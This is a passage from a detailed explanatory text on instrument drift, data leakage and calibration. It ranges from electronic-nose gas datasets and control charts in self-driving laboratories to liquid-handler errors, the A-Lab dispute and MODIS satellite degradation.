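| Ten blocks of 20, each with ten of A and ten of B, shuffled | about 0.004, in either direction | 53% |

Strict alternation nearly removes the effect of slow drift but makes each gas perfectly predictable from the one before it. A full shuffle removes that clue, but one gas may by chance be measured slightly more often late in the campaign. Shuffling within blocks that each contain every gas once is better than either. With ten gases, knowing the previous gas raises the chance of guessing the next one only from 10% to 11%.

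None of these orders removes the drift, which still adds random error to the input. But the blocks let you remove much of it later. If every session contains the same mix of gases, subtracting the session's average removes the session's offset and leaves the differences between gases intact. In the wind-tunnel set, where a session usually contains one gas, the same subtraction would remove the gas's signal along with the drift.

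The same rule applies to anything else the team varies. Dennler and colleagues also recommend randomizing the order of wind speeds and heater voltages. A laboratory with two instruments should measure some samples of every class on each, and if several technicians prepare the samples, no technician should prepare only one class.

### Blanks, references and a log

Dennler and colleagues' first recommendation is to measure a reference gas at short intervals. Each block should contain at least one reference and one blank, a measurement without a sample. Together they track the offset and the gain, as the two baths did for the thermometer. In a block of ten gases, the two extra measurements take a sixth of the time. A laboratory can plot the results on control charts as they come in, but it has to schedule the measurements from the beginning.

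References should appear at random positions in the block. If they always come first, the sensors measure them after the longest rest, and those readings may not represent the sensors' state an hour later.

The log should give the actual time of every measurement, because the order can differ from the planned one. It should also include ambient temperature and humidity. Dennler and colleagues praise the makers of the wind-tunnel dataset for publishing raw signals with timestamps, which many groups don't do. Without those signals and timestamps, the fault would probably have stayed hidden.

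### Testing whether the label leaks

Anyone who has the signal from before each exposure can repeat the test on their own data. Dennler (2022) released the analysis code under an open licence, but a few lines of code are enough. The tester cuts off everything after the sample arrives, trains a simple classifier on what is left, and compares its score with the score from always guessing the most common label. A random split is the right choice here because the aim is to find any clue that a model scored on a random split could use. For a numerical label such as concentration, the tester fits a regression and checks whether it predicts better than always guessing the average.

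With ten equally common gases and 40 test recordings, guessing scores 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A score of 15% could therefore easily be luck, but 30% indicates a leak. For images, which have no pre-exposure signal, the same test can use a corner without tissue or an empty part of the slide.

Passing the blank test does not rule out drift in sensitivity. In clean air the gain multiplies a true value of zero, so a sensor that has lost two-thirds of its sensitivity can still give the same blank reading. If the laboratory measured one gas before the loss and another after it, a model could recognise the second gas by its weak response, and the blank test would still come out at chance.

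In the clock test, the tester ignores the sensors and predicts each label by copying the label of the measurement nearest in time. In the wind-tunnel set, this would be right almost every time, failing only where one batch ends and the next begins. When the measurements are taken in random order, it scores at chance. A high score doesn't prove that a model has used drift to predict the labels, but it means a random test split can't rule that out.

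### What randomising costs

Each wind-tunnel recording took 380 seconds including the purge, so 18,000 of them took 1,900 hours. A random order would not have lengthened the purge, which followed every recording anyway. The extra work would have come from changing gases. The files list three flow controllers for ten gases, so staff probably had to reconnect cylinders.

If each gas change takes ten minutes, a fully random order adds 2,700 hours and more than doubles the length of the campaign, because the gas changes for nine out of ten recordings, or about 16,200 times. The team could instead have divided the work into 90 sessions of about a day, each covering all ten gases in a new random order, with 20 recordings of each gas in a row. That needs 900 changes and adds 150 hours, or 8%.

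Runs of 20 protect against slow drift but not against traces of the previous gas, because 19 of the 20 recordings follow another recording of the same gas. A longer purge may fix this, and the blank test will show whether it did. The tester should hold out whole sessions for the blank test, since recordings from the same run would otherwise be in both the training and test sets.

The sensors may also need time to settle after a change. *Metane\Propane semiconductor sensor's data*, a collection of one-minute measurements, comes with a strong recommendation to skip the first five measurements after each new gas because they are distorted. This discards a quarter of the data in runs of 20 measurements and a tenth in runs of 50. Juny Pina and colleagues avoided this loss by not purging or waiting at all. Their 20-second exposures were too short for the sensors to settle, so the classifier had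 to learn each gas from many different starting states. This makes the task harder, but it is closer to how a portable detector is exposed to gas in use.

### When the order cannot be random

If a gas or sample type is available only at certain times, Dennler and colleagues advise measuring each one in several batches at separate times and testing the model on batches it has not seen. Each needs at least two batches, and more are better, because with only two the test depends on how the sensors happened to behave on one occasion.

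Some labels inherently change with time, as when the cooking oil goes rancid while the electronic nose ages. The laboratory can't randomize the order in which a bottle ages, but it can open a new bottle every week, so that on any day it measures oil of several ages. If freezing preserves the samples, it can also store them and measure them all at the end in random order.

Data recorded in a poor order may still be good for other questions. Dennler and colleagues argue that studies estimating the distance to the gas source from the wind-tunnel recordings are unaffected, because they use the rapid fluctuations of the plume and don't identify the gas. This is plausible, and one team has confirmed the result with new recordings. But the distances were also recorded in sequence, so it is safer to repeat the blank test with distance as the label.

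If each label was recorded in its own batch and nobody measured references, no later analysis can separate the label from the drift. A program that learns to remove all differences between batches will also remove the differences between the gases. The only remedy is to measure again, and a few hundred recordings in shuffled order are enough to test whether the old model detects anything other than the recording date.

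## Checking for drift in an automated laboratory

Repeating a measurement takes little work in an automated laboratory, where robots handle the samples and the instruments run day and night. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on earlier results. Staff can add a known sample to the queue at any time, so they can find drift within days instead of years, but they have to plan these checks. If a laboratory runs 48 experiments a day and a fault goes unnoticed for a week, 336 results are in doubt, and the software has already used all of them to decide what to try next.

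### Charting a reference sample

For example, a plate reader, which measures how much light the liquid in each small well absorbs, might read the same stable dye solution every morning. Over 20 ordinary mornings, the readings average 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.005. A control chart plots each new reading by date, with a centre line at 1.000 and limits on either side. The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, sets the limits three standard deviations from the centre, at 0.985 and 1.015, and a reading outside them is a signal to investigate.

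The Shewhart rule looks at each reading alone, so it ignores a run of readings that are all slightly high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up:

new sum = old sum + (reading − centre) / standard deviation − 0.5

The chart keeps a running sum of how far readings are above their expected value, subtracting an allowance of 0.5 from each deviation so that ordinary scatter doesn't build up. If the sum falls below zero, it resets to zero. The chart signals when the sum passes 5. A second sum does the same for readings that are too low.

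Suppose the reader drifts upward by 0.2 standard deviations a day, which is 0.001 in absorbance. Without noise, the sum stays at zero for the first two days and then grows.

| Day | Drift (standard deviations) | Drift minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
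| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.4 |

CUSUM signals on day 10, when the reader is 1% high. The mean reaches the Shewhart limit on day 15, when the reader is 1.5% high.

Noise in real readings narrows the gap, because a reading that happens to come out high can cross the Shewhart limit early. With normally distributed noise, the Shewhart rule signals on about day 11 on average and CUSUM on about day 9. CUSUM has a bigger advantage with small, lasting shifts. If the reader jumps by one standard deviation and stays there, CUSUM takes about 10 readings on average to signal and the Shewhart rule takes 44. For a jump of three standard deviations, the Shewhart rule is slightly quicker, at 2.0 readings against 2.6 for CUSUM. A laboratory that worries about both slow ageing and sudden breakage can run the two together, but it will get more false alarms.

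Both rules give false alarms on a healthy instrument. For normally distributed readings, the Shewhart rule gives one about every 370 readings and the two-sided CUSUM about every 465, or roughly once a year with one reference reading a day. A laboratory with 20 instruments and six reference readings a day on each would get a Shewhart false alarm about every three days, and its staff would probably soon stop responding to them. Limits at four standard deviations would cut that to about one every four months, but a drift of 0.2 standard deviations a day would then take 20 days to reach the limit.

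These rates also assume that the standard deviation is right. A standard deviation from 20 readings is uncertain by about 16%. If it is 16% too small, the limits are too tight and the Shewhart rule gives a false alarm every 85 readings on average. Ten repeats in a single hour give a worse estimate because they leave out day-to-day variation. If that variation is as large as the scatter within the hour, the rule gives a false alarm every 29 readings.

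A reference tests only the equipment it passes through. A sealed dye solution tests the plate reader, while fresh dye that the robot dispenses each morning tests the pipette and the reader together. If the fresh dye reads 5% low and the sealed dye's reading hasn't changed, the fault is probably in the pipette or the dye stock. Many dyes fade in light, so a second reference made of a different material helps to tell a fading sample from a drifting reader.

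### Errors in dispensing

A robot's pipette can drift, just as a plate reader can. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) notes that liquid handlers need routine checks because their components can fail over time. When the pipette delivers too little liquid, the data set still lists the volume set in the software, so the model's inputs are wrong.

The standard way to check a liquid-handling robot is to weigh the liquid it dispenses. *RoboCulture* (2025) followed the international standard, ISO 8655-6, which separates the systematic error in the average delivered volume from the random error between repeats. In *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026), the robot presses the plunger of an ordinary pipette for a set time. The team weighed seven volumes in mixed order on three days, correcting for water that evaporated from the plate between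 weighings. Up to 1.8 milligrams evaporated each minute, nearly 2% of a 100-microlitre dose.

From 200 to 1,000 microlitres, the average delivery was within 2% of the target. Smaller doses were less reliable. A leftover drop of 5 to 20 microlitres in the tip changes a dose of 100 microlitres by 5 to 20%, but a dose of 1,000 by 0.5 to 2%. Because the drop acts as an offset, a pipette that passes a check at its largest volume can still be badly wrong at its smallest.

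Few laboratories weigh every dose. Expensive liquid handlers record the pressure in each tip as it fills and compare it with the expected curve. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in academic self-driving laboratories, has no such monitoring, according to *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026). If it draws up an air bubble, its log still shows a completed transfer.

Setty and colleagues pointed a camera at the pipette and trained a program on images of normal operation so that it could flag anything unusual. They planted 38 failures among 64 recorded transfers. The F1-score was 0.71 with a pipette that holds up to 1,000 microlitres and 0.47 with one that holds up to 20. In live trials, the system detected a missing tip five times out of five and a partial dose of dye three times out of five for each of two colours. It detected none of five partial doses of water, because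 clear liquid is hard to see on camera. All these faults were deliberate, so we can learn little from the trials about how often such failures happen in a real campaign.

Setty and colleagues came across one real fault. Of the 11 supposedly correct programs they had collected from the robot maker's tutorials and protocol library, two reused a pipette tip where the assay needed a fresh one. A control chart on the plate reader would not show this fault, because the reader is working properly.

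Dispensing errors can also change what a model learns about chemistry. Ekins, Olechno and Williams (2013), in *Dispensing Processes Impact Apparent Biological Activity*, reanalysed measurements from AstraZeneca patents on 14 compounds that block a protein called EphB4. The company had measured each compound's IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity, in two ways. In the first, a robot with plastic tips diluted the compound in steps. In the second, a machine used sound to transfer the compound into the test wells without tips or intermediate dilutions.

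Every compound looked more potent with the acoustic method, by factors ranging from 1.5 to 276.5. This variation makes the difference harder to correct than a constant factor. The logarithms of the two sets of values had an R² of only 0.25, and the ranking from one method did not significantly predict the ranking from the other.

Serial dilution can compound a small error. If each step should mix one part of solution with two parts of solvent but transfers 5% too little solution, the concentration is 3% low after one step and 29% low after ten. The compound then looks weaker than it is because its real concentration is below the recorded one. This mechanism alone can't produce a factor of 276.5, and Ekins and colleagues also point to earlier work on chemicals that leach out of plastic tips.

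They then used each set of values to build a pharmacophore, a three-dimensional pattern of the chemical features a molecule needs to bind. The pattern from the acoustic data had two water-repelling features, and the one from the tip-based data had none. Crystal structures of the protein with bound molecules support the acoustic version. The software could generate a pattern from eight of ten structures, and all eight patterns included water-repelling features. A chemist using the tip-based pattern would have looked for the wrong kind of molecule.

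The crystal structures are the best part of this evidence. A follow-up test on 12 further compounds is much weaker, since only two had acoustic measurements and none was measured with both methods. The dispensing machine and the dilution method changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and one of the three authors worked for Labcyte, which made the acoustic machine. Larger comparisons that Ekins and colleagues collected point the same way but show smaller differences. In one set of 1,090 compounds, 24% appeared more than three times weaker with tips and another 8% gave no value. In a set of only four compounds, three went the other way.

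Ekins and colleagues asked public databases to record the dispensing method next to each potency value. The method also belongs in the table of calibration details, alongside the instrument's serial number. Without the dispensing method, a model trained on pooled potencies cannot distinguish a weak compound from a badly diluted one.

### Batches and plate positions in cell images

Cell images combine several of these problems because they depend on the age of the stain, the health of the cells, the microscope and the pipetting. Laboratories process the plates in batches, and each batch can look different. RxRx1, a public set of microscope images of human cells, addresses this by repeating the same 1,108 genetic treatments in 51 experiments, so users can train a model on some experiments and test it on others. JUMP Cell Painting, a larger collection, pools images from several laboratories,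 which adds differences between sites.

Position on the plate can also help identify errors. A standard plate has 96 wells, 36 of them on the edge, where liquid evaporates faster. If an edge well loses 5% of its water, the drug in it becomes about 5% more concentrated. If a laboratory always puts one treatment in the same edge well, ten repeat plates will share the error, and a model trained to recognise the treatment can also learn the effects of being on the edge.

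A test similar to the clock test for gas recordings works here. The tester predicts each well's treatment by copying the label from the same position on another plate. The predictions are always correct if every plate has the same layout, and no better than chance if the layout is shuffled for each plate.

Untreated control wells can act as the reference material. The laboratory charts their average brightness from plate to plate and compares each treated well with the controls on its own plate. The controls need to be spread across the plate, because if they all sit in the two outer columns, subtracting them puts the edge effect into every treated well.

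### What the A-Lab dispute was about

The best-known dispute over results from an automated laboratory concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, and it could easily be mistaken for a dispute about a calibration failure. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described robots that mix and heat powders and then measure the product by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles set by the spacing of its atoms, and software matched the pattern of peaks to candidate compounds. The paper originally claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

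Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and concluded that none was new. They found at least one problem in 35. The computed pattern fitted the data very poorly in 18 cases, and the structure in the fit was not the one predicted in eight. In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the ordered arrangement of metal atoms that was supposed to distinguish the new compound from a known, disordered one. Three products were correctly identified but were already on record.

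None of these is a calibration error. In one example, the predicted compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. An angle error in the diffractometer would shift the peak but not remove it. Other pairs of metals, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays so similarly that even a perfectly calibrated instrument could hardly distinguish the ordered compound from the disordered one. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), which describes attempts to make 34 predicted compounds by a different method, says that analysts can judge disorder from powder diffraction only if they fit both the ordered and disordered models to the data.

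Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, accepted part of the criticism. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive from diffraction alone. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The 36 they upheld are a different set from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, since the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of its target as a success and its critics count it as a known material.

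Calibration would matter for a finer question, such as how much nickel is in the product. The spacing in magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms and in nickel oxide 4.172, and a mixture falls in between. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 implies 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. If the instrument overstated spacings by 0.1%, the estimate would be off by ten percentage points. The A-Lab's software fits one geometric error for every sample, the shift that appears when the powder sits too high or too low in its holder. But the reanalysis used the original patterns, so it couldn't reveal any instrument error that the fit had missed. The dispute therefore provides no evidence about whether the diffractometer drifted.

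The A-Lab's software kept a list of the reactions it had observed and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from the list, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. A misread pattern could therefore put a wrong reaction on the list and cause the software to skip recipes it should have tested.

### When the search follows the drift

Shuffling the order of measurements protects a planned data set against drift, but software can't shuffle its experiments when it chooses each one based on the last result.

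A small simulation without noise shows the effect. A reaction's true yield peaks at 80% at 60 °C and falls by 0.02 × (temperature − 60)² percentage points on either side. The software starts at 50 °C and moves up in steps of 2 °C as long as the measured yield rises. If the first step lowers the measured yield, it tries the other direction. The detector drifts by one percentage point per experiment.

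| Drift per experiment | Temperature chosen | Measured yield | True yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 °C | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| +1 point | 72 °C | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| −1 point | 50 °C | 78.0% | 78.0% |

With upward drift, each experiment looks better than the one before, so the search continues 12 degrees past the best temperature, until the real loss per step is larger than the drift. It then reports a yield 11 points above the true one. With downward drift, the first step in either direction appears to lower the yield, so the software returns its starting point as the best.

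The laboratory can check for drift by repeating an earlier setting. Fitting a better curve to the results wouldn't help, because temperature and time rose together in exact proportion and either could explain a trend. In the upward case, the reading at 60 °C was 85% the first time and would be 93% if the laboratory repeated it at the end. The recipe is the same, so the detector must have changed over the eight experiments, or possibly the ingredients.

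More sophisticated optimisers have the same weakness. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. If the model assumes that the same setting always gives the same average result, upward drift makes recently visited regions look better than those visited earlier.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, compared Bayesian optimisation with Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, on a real robot. The task was to mix three dyes and water to match a target absorbance at three wavelengths. Each of six campaigns ran for 48 mixtures over about four hours. Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation matched the first two after 21 and 34 mixtures and failed to match the third.

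The AI model wrote its own analysis code, checked for drift, gave recent readings more weight, and repeated similar mixtures when it judged that only noise was left. The repeats are the useful part, for the same reason as the second visit to 60 °C. Giving more weight to recent readings only makes the model follow the drifting scale more closely. The study ran one campaign per method and target, so it can't show whether the drift checks contributed to the faster results.

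Qin and colleagues counted a mixture as a match if it fell within the plate reader's accuracy specification, which allows a difference of 0.020 at 600 nanometres and an absorbance of 1.0. They made the targets by mixing dyes and measuring them, so a constant 2% error in the reader would cancel. But if the reader drifted by 2% between measuring the target and measuring the final mixtures, the drift would equal the whole tolerance, and a perfect match could be counted as a miss.

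*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) simulated a constant calibration error by multiplying every measurement by 1.2 or 0.8, with the target on the same altered scale. The best method that kept measuring and updating its model needed about 3.2 measurements to succeed, while a model that had been perfect before the change and never updated needed between 5.8 and 7.3. This is encouraging for a laboratory whose instrument is wrong by a fixed factor, but it doesn't extend to drift, because an instrument that changes during the search gives the updating model measurements on different scales.

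### Pausing, quarantining and starting again

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* sets out a procedure for running such a campaign:

1. Mix stable reference materials, blanks and controls in with the campaign samples, and keep the repeat measurements.
2. Fix the trigger before the run, for example a limit on a control chart.
3. When the trigger fires, pause the optimiser.
4. Quarantine all observations since the last valid check.
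5. Recalibrate, and measure the references again before resuming.
6. Report which records were invalid, and whether the conclusions change without them.

Fixing the trigger beforehand stops the team from deciding after a good result that an alarm was nothing to worry about.

The fourth step needs care when a fault develops slowly. The plate reader passed its check on day 9 with a CUSUM of 4.9, then triggered the alarm on day 10. If the team treats day 9 as the last valid check, it quarantines one day of data and keeps a week of readings that were already up to 0.9% high. Quarantining everything from day 3 is safer, because the sum was last at zero on day 2. With noisy readings, the last zero is only an estimate of when the drift began, so a careful team would go back a little further. For a sudden fault, such as a blocked tip, going back one check may be enough.

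More frequent checks reduce the loss. If the plate reader measures the reference six times a day instead of once, the same drift triggers the CUSUM on day 6 instead of day 10. Alongside 48 experiments a day, the six references take up a ninth of all runs. False alarms from the CUSUM become six times as frequent, about one every 77 days, and each one requires a recalibration.

The laboratory should measure the reference before adjusting the instrument, since only that reading applies to the quarantined data. A second reading afterward shows whether the adjustment worked and gives the chart its new starting point.

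The optimiser then has to refit its model without the quarantined results, but it can't undo the choices it made because of them. In the temperature example, the laboratory could delete every reading after the drift began, but it would still have run half its experiments above 60 °C. If the budget allows, it is better to repeat a few of the old settings first, including the best one, so the search restarts from measurements on a single scale.

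Some laboratories check every result before the optimiser receives it. A run log in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) shows an AI agent rejecting a spectrum because its peak was too wide, at 0.2782 parts per million, and repeating the experiment. The repeat also failed, at 0.2152. A human operator asked for one more try, and the agent started a third run whose result would go to the optimiser only if it passed the check. Such checks keep bad spectra out of the model, but they must test the quality of the measurement and be unrelated to the yield, or repeating until something passes will favour certain results. Repeats also weaken the check, because a bad setup that passes by luck one time in five will pass at least once in three tries 49% of the time. The laboratory still needs a reference, since a detector that reads 5% high can produce narrow peaks.

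Quarantined and failed runs should stay in the record with their status marked. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* distinguishes valid low results, failed executions and unclear signals, and recommends that the laboratory count all of them as attempts. Deleting failures makes the campaign look more reliable than it was and removes the evidence needed to find the fault. Szymanski and colleagues report that the A-Lab's hardware raised errors at an average rate of 3.9% over a year and a half, but that figure wouldn't include slow drift, which raises no error message.

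The log also needs reliable times. Setty and colleagues found that the robot's clock and the computer's typically differed by about 25 seconds, enough to match a reading to the wrong well. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) addresses older data without such a log. It uses several years of files from an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine probe, to try to reconstruct the probe's likely state and calibration.

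Before a campaign ends, the winning recipe needs retesting on a recalibrated instrument, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly luck. Among 48 equally good recipes, the highest reading will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value, even without drift.

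## Checking for drift in a satellite that cannot be brought back

An automated laboratory can measure the same dye every morning and plot the results on a control chart. A satellite 700 kilometres above the ground has only the references it was launched with, and those age too, so its data managers need another way to tell whether a change in the readings came from the Earth or from the instrument.

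### Why the readings can't decide

Suppose a satellite measures a forest's reflectance, the share of sunlight it sends back, and records an average of 0.200 in 2002 and 0.186 in 2012. The forest may have darkened by 7% while the gain stayed at 1.00, the gain may have fallen to 0.93 while the forest stayed the same, or both changes may have happened to a smaller degree. The reading is the product of the gain and the true reflectance, both unknown, so for any history of the gain, some history of the forest gives exactly the recorded numbers.

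More data doesn't help distinguish a weaker sensor from a darker forest. A statistical drift test calculates how improbable the difference between two samples would be if nothing had changed. If each year supplies a million independent pixels with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap of 0.014 is about 200 standard errors. This leaves no doubt that something changed, but the result would be the same for either cause.

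Knowing how nature behaves can sometimes help distinguish instrument drift from real change. A forest doesn't lose leaves faster where the satellite looks straight down than where it looks sideways, so a trend that depends on the viewing angle probably comes from the instrument. If the instrument loses gain equally at every angle, this pattern doesn't appear, and detecting the loss requires another instrument or a target of known brightness.

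The best-documented case is the MODIS instrument on NASA's Terra satellite. Lyapustin, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific impact of MODIS C5 calibration degradation and C6+ improvements*, call separating sensor trends from changes in the Earth "a very challenging and often unproductive task". Separating them for Terra took a long record and matching reports from specialists in ocean colour, haze, cloud and vegetation.

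### A white plate that darkened

One MODIS instrument has collected data aboard the Terra satellite since 2000, and another aboard its twin, Aqua, since 2002. Their designers planned for six years of operation. Each records light in 36 wavelength bands, using a rotating two-sided mirror to scan the Earth.

MODIS calibrates itself in orbit by viewing a solar diffuser, a white plate that scatters sunlight into the instrument. The Sun's brightness is well known, and the builders measured the plate's reflectance before launch, so the reading gives the gain. However, sunlight gradually darkens the plate, especially at short wavelengths. A stability monitor tracks the darkening, and a door shields the plate between calibrations.

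An error in the plate's assumed reflectance carries over into the data. Suppose the plate receives 100 units of sunlight, the calibration team believes it reflects 90 of them, and the instrument reads 81. The team calculates a gain of 0.90. If the plate actually reflects 95, the true gain is about 0.85, and every scene comes out about 5% too dark.

In May 2003 the door on Terra malfunctioned, and the operators left it open permanently. The plate has darkened faster since then. It now sends less light to the stability monitor, which may therefore track the darkening less accurately.

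Lyapustin and colleagues also describe an earlier accident. In a prelaunch test, part of another door overheated, and its paint evaporated and coated some of the optics, including the scanning mirror. Technicians cleaned the parts, but nobody remeasured how the mirror's response varied with angle, so its exact state at launch is unknown.

The angle matters because the mirror views the Earth at angles of incidence from 10.5° to 65.5°, but the diffuser only at 50.25° and the Moon only at 11.25°. For years the calibration team drew a straight line between those two points to estimate the response at other angles. Suppose the mirror's response fell by 2% at both points but by 5% halfway between them. The straight line would show a 2% loss everywhere, and ground viewed at the halfway angle would look about 3% darker than it was. By the next recalibration, the team had enough evidence to conclude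 that Terra's mirror was changing unevenly like this.

### How a fading blue band turned forests brown

Wang, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of sensor degradation on the MODIS NDVI time series*, measured the degradation using deserts that appear not to change. With the calibration then in use, Terra's blue-band readings had fallen by nearly 7% near the centre of the image over a decade. Aqua's blue, red and near-infrared readings had each changed by less than 2%.

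The vegetation index described earlier, NDVI, uses only red and near-infrared light, but the blue band affects it through the haze correction. Haze scatters blue light strongly, so the software uses the blue band to estimate how much haze lies between the satellite and the ground. If the band loses sensitivity, the software underestimates the haze and leaves some of the light scattered by haze in the red measurement, where healthy plants are dark. For the field in the earlier example, an extra 0.005 in red reflectance lowers the index from 0.80 to 0.78. Spread over ten years, that is a false decline of about 0.002 a year.

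Wang and colleagues simulated this effect. They started with typical reflectances for tundra and forest, calculated what a satellite would record through different amounts of haze, and reduced the results by the measured losses for each year from 2000 to 2010. They then ran the dimmed values through a simplified version of the correction software. The vegetation stayed constant, but near the centre of the image the index fell by about 0.003 a year under moderate haze and by more than 0.004 under heavy haze. Towards one edge it rose. Leaving the red and near-infrared bands undimmed made little difference near the centre, because those two bands had lost similar fractions of their signal and a gain common to both cancels in a ratio.

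The simulation probably overstates the damage because it estimated haze from the blue band alone, while the real software uses three bands over land. When Wang and colleagues used the decline in haze that Terra's own product reported, the index fell by only about 0.001 a year. Their range is 0.001 to 0.004, and the lower end looks closer to typical conditions.

Even the lower figure matters, because real trends are about as small. In another simulation, Wang and colleagues gave 11-year records a known trend, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.015, and subtracted a drift of 0.003 a year. Almost half of the true greening trends of 0.006 a year disappeared or came out with the wrong sign. With a drift of 0.001, more than half of the trends between −0.002 and +0.004 went undetected, but drift caused only some of these misses, because with that much noise a perfect instrument would also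 miss most trends below about 0.003.

In real data for boreal North America from 2002 to 2010, Terra showed a significant decline in the index over 17.4% of the area and Aqua over 6.7%. Where both satellites showed a significant trend, Terra's was lower by 0.002 a year on average, which is within the simulated range. The two instruments use the same software and observe the same forests, so most of the gap must come from the instruments or from their different observation times, which didn't change during those years.

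Polarisation caused a separate problem. When air scatters sunlight, the light waves vibrate more in one direction than in others, especially in the blue. An instrument that responds more to one direction than another will mismeasure the brightness of this light. MODIS cannot check its sensitivity to polarisation in orbit. Lyapustin and colleagues found that this sensitivity grew rapidly on one side of Terra's mirror from about 2007. The other side followed around 2009, with about half the effect.

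The error was largest in winter, when the Sun is low and more of the light reaching the satellite is polarised, so it repeated every year like a natural seasonal change. In some images it left stripes 10 kilometres wide, one for each sweep of the mirror, and made the ground look purple. These faults are easy to recognise in a single image, but a monthly average removes the stripes and keeps the false seasonal pattern.

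Ocean specialists noticed Terra's problems first, in 2008, because the light they need is a small part of what the satellite receives. If the water supplies a tenth of the signal and the air the rest, a 1% error in gain becomes a 10% error in the water's brightness. Most users of land and atmosphere data saw no obvious sign of trouble until 2009 or 2010.

### What recalibration reversed

NASA reprocesses the whole MODIS archive when it learns more about the instruments, and calls each version a numbered Collection. Collection 5 contained the faults described above. For Collection 6, the calibration team added observations of stable deserts at many mirror angles.

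*Reanalysis of global terrestrial vegetation trends from MODIS products* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2017) compares the two versions over the world's vegetated land, using NDVI and a second index, EVI, whose formula includes the blue band directly. *Impact of MODIS sensor calibration updates on Greenland Ice Sheet surface reflectance* (Casey, Polashenski and colleagues, 2017) compares them over summer snow and ice.

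| Trend | Terra, Collection 5 | Terra, Collection 6 | Aqua, Collection 5 | Aqua, Collection 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global EVI, % a year | −0.14 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.27 |
| Global NDVI, % a year | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Greenland dry snow, blue reflectance per decade | −0.051 | +0.003 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Greenland wet snow and ice, blue reflectance per decade | −0.054 | −0.017 | −0.019 | −0.018 |

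The Terra vegetation figures cover 2001 to 2015, and the Aqua figures cover 2003 to 2015. Terra's EVI fell by about 2% over its period in one version of the data and rose by about 4% in the other, although both versions came from the same raw signals, recorded by the same satellite over the same plants.

Not all of that reversal is necessarily due to calibration, because Collection 6 also changed how the software selects images and calculates EVI. Zhang and colleagues checked a desert site in Egypt, where EVI fell steadily in Collection 5 but showed no significant trend in Collection 6. This check is limited because NASA had used stable deserts to recalibrate the instrument. Better evidence comes from comparing Terra and Aqua, whose annual global EVI had a correlation of −0.55 in Collection 5 and 0.95 in Collection 6. NDVI from a different series of weather satellites also matches the new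 version reasonably well and has a correlation of 0.75 with Terra's.

False trends had appeared in the atmospheric data too. In Collection 5, Terra's estimate of haze over land fell by 27% a decade while Aqua's stayed level. Cloud thickness over land fell by 17% a decade in Terra's data and by 5% in Aqua's.

The Greenland result had looked like an important climate finding because darker snow absorbs more sunlight and melts sooner. Terra's data showed the high, dry interior darkening fastest at short wavelengths, as it would if more dust were landing there, but field sampling had found no increase in dust or soot. In Collection 6 the decline in the interior is gone. The remaining changes make little physical sense, because red reflectance falls slightly while blue rises, and dust or growing snow grains would move both in the same direction. Casey and colleagues conclude that the visible brightness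 of the dry snow is stable as far as MODIS can measure.

NASA's *Sensor Degradation Leads to Calibration Improvements* attributes the ice sheet's apparent darkening to the sensor. That is right about the interior but too broad for the whole ice sheet. At lower elevations, where snow melts in summer, reflectance still declines in every band and in both instruments, and in visible light the decline is roughly a third to half of Terra's earlier rate. Year-to-year variation there is so large that the decline is not significant at the 5% level in any single Terra band, but it is probably real because independent records show more melting.

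Zhang and colleagues list several published findings that may need re-examining, including a drought-related decline in global plant growth from 2000 to 2009 and widespread browning of the Congo rainforest. They also warn that ecosystem models calibrated on Collection 5 or older data may need recalibrating. A machine-learned model would be vulnerable to the same drift, whether it used the index as an input or as a label.

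### Twins, deserts, the Moon and the ground

A second instrument of the same design can show that something is wrong, but not which of the two is at fault. For haze, AERONET, a network of ground stations that measure haze by pointing instruments at the Sun, settled the question. Its measurements matched Aqua's. Aqua wasn't perfect either. In its Collection 5 data, EVI declined across 68% of a desert region stretching from northern Africa to western Asia, compared with 86% for Terra. Both figures drop to around 30% in Collection 6. Two instruments of the same design can also fail in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

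Deserts are useful for checking drift because sand changes little over decades and clouds are rare. Teams use sites such as Libya 4 in the Libyan desert and correct each reading for the angles of the Sun and the satellite. Before applying their final correction, Lyapustin and colleagues found that the same deserts appeared to brighten by 0.35% a decade in Terra's near-infrared band and darken by 0.62% a decade in Aqua's. The same deserts could not have done both, so at least one instrument was still drifting.

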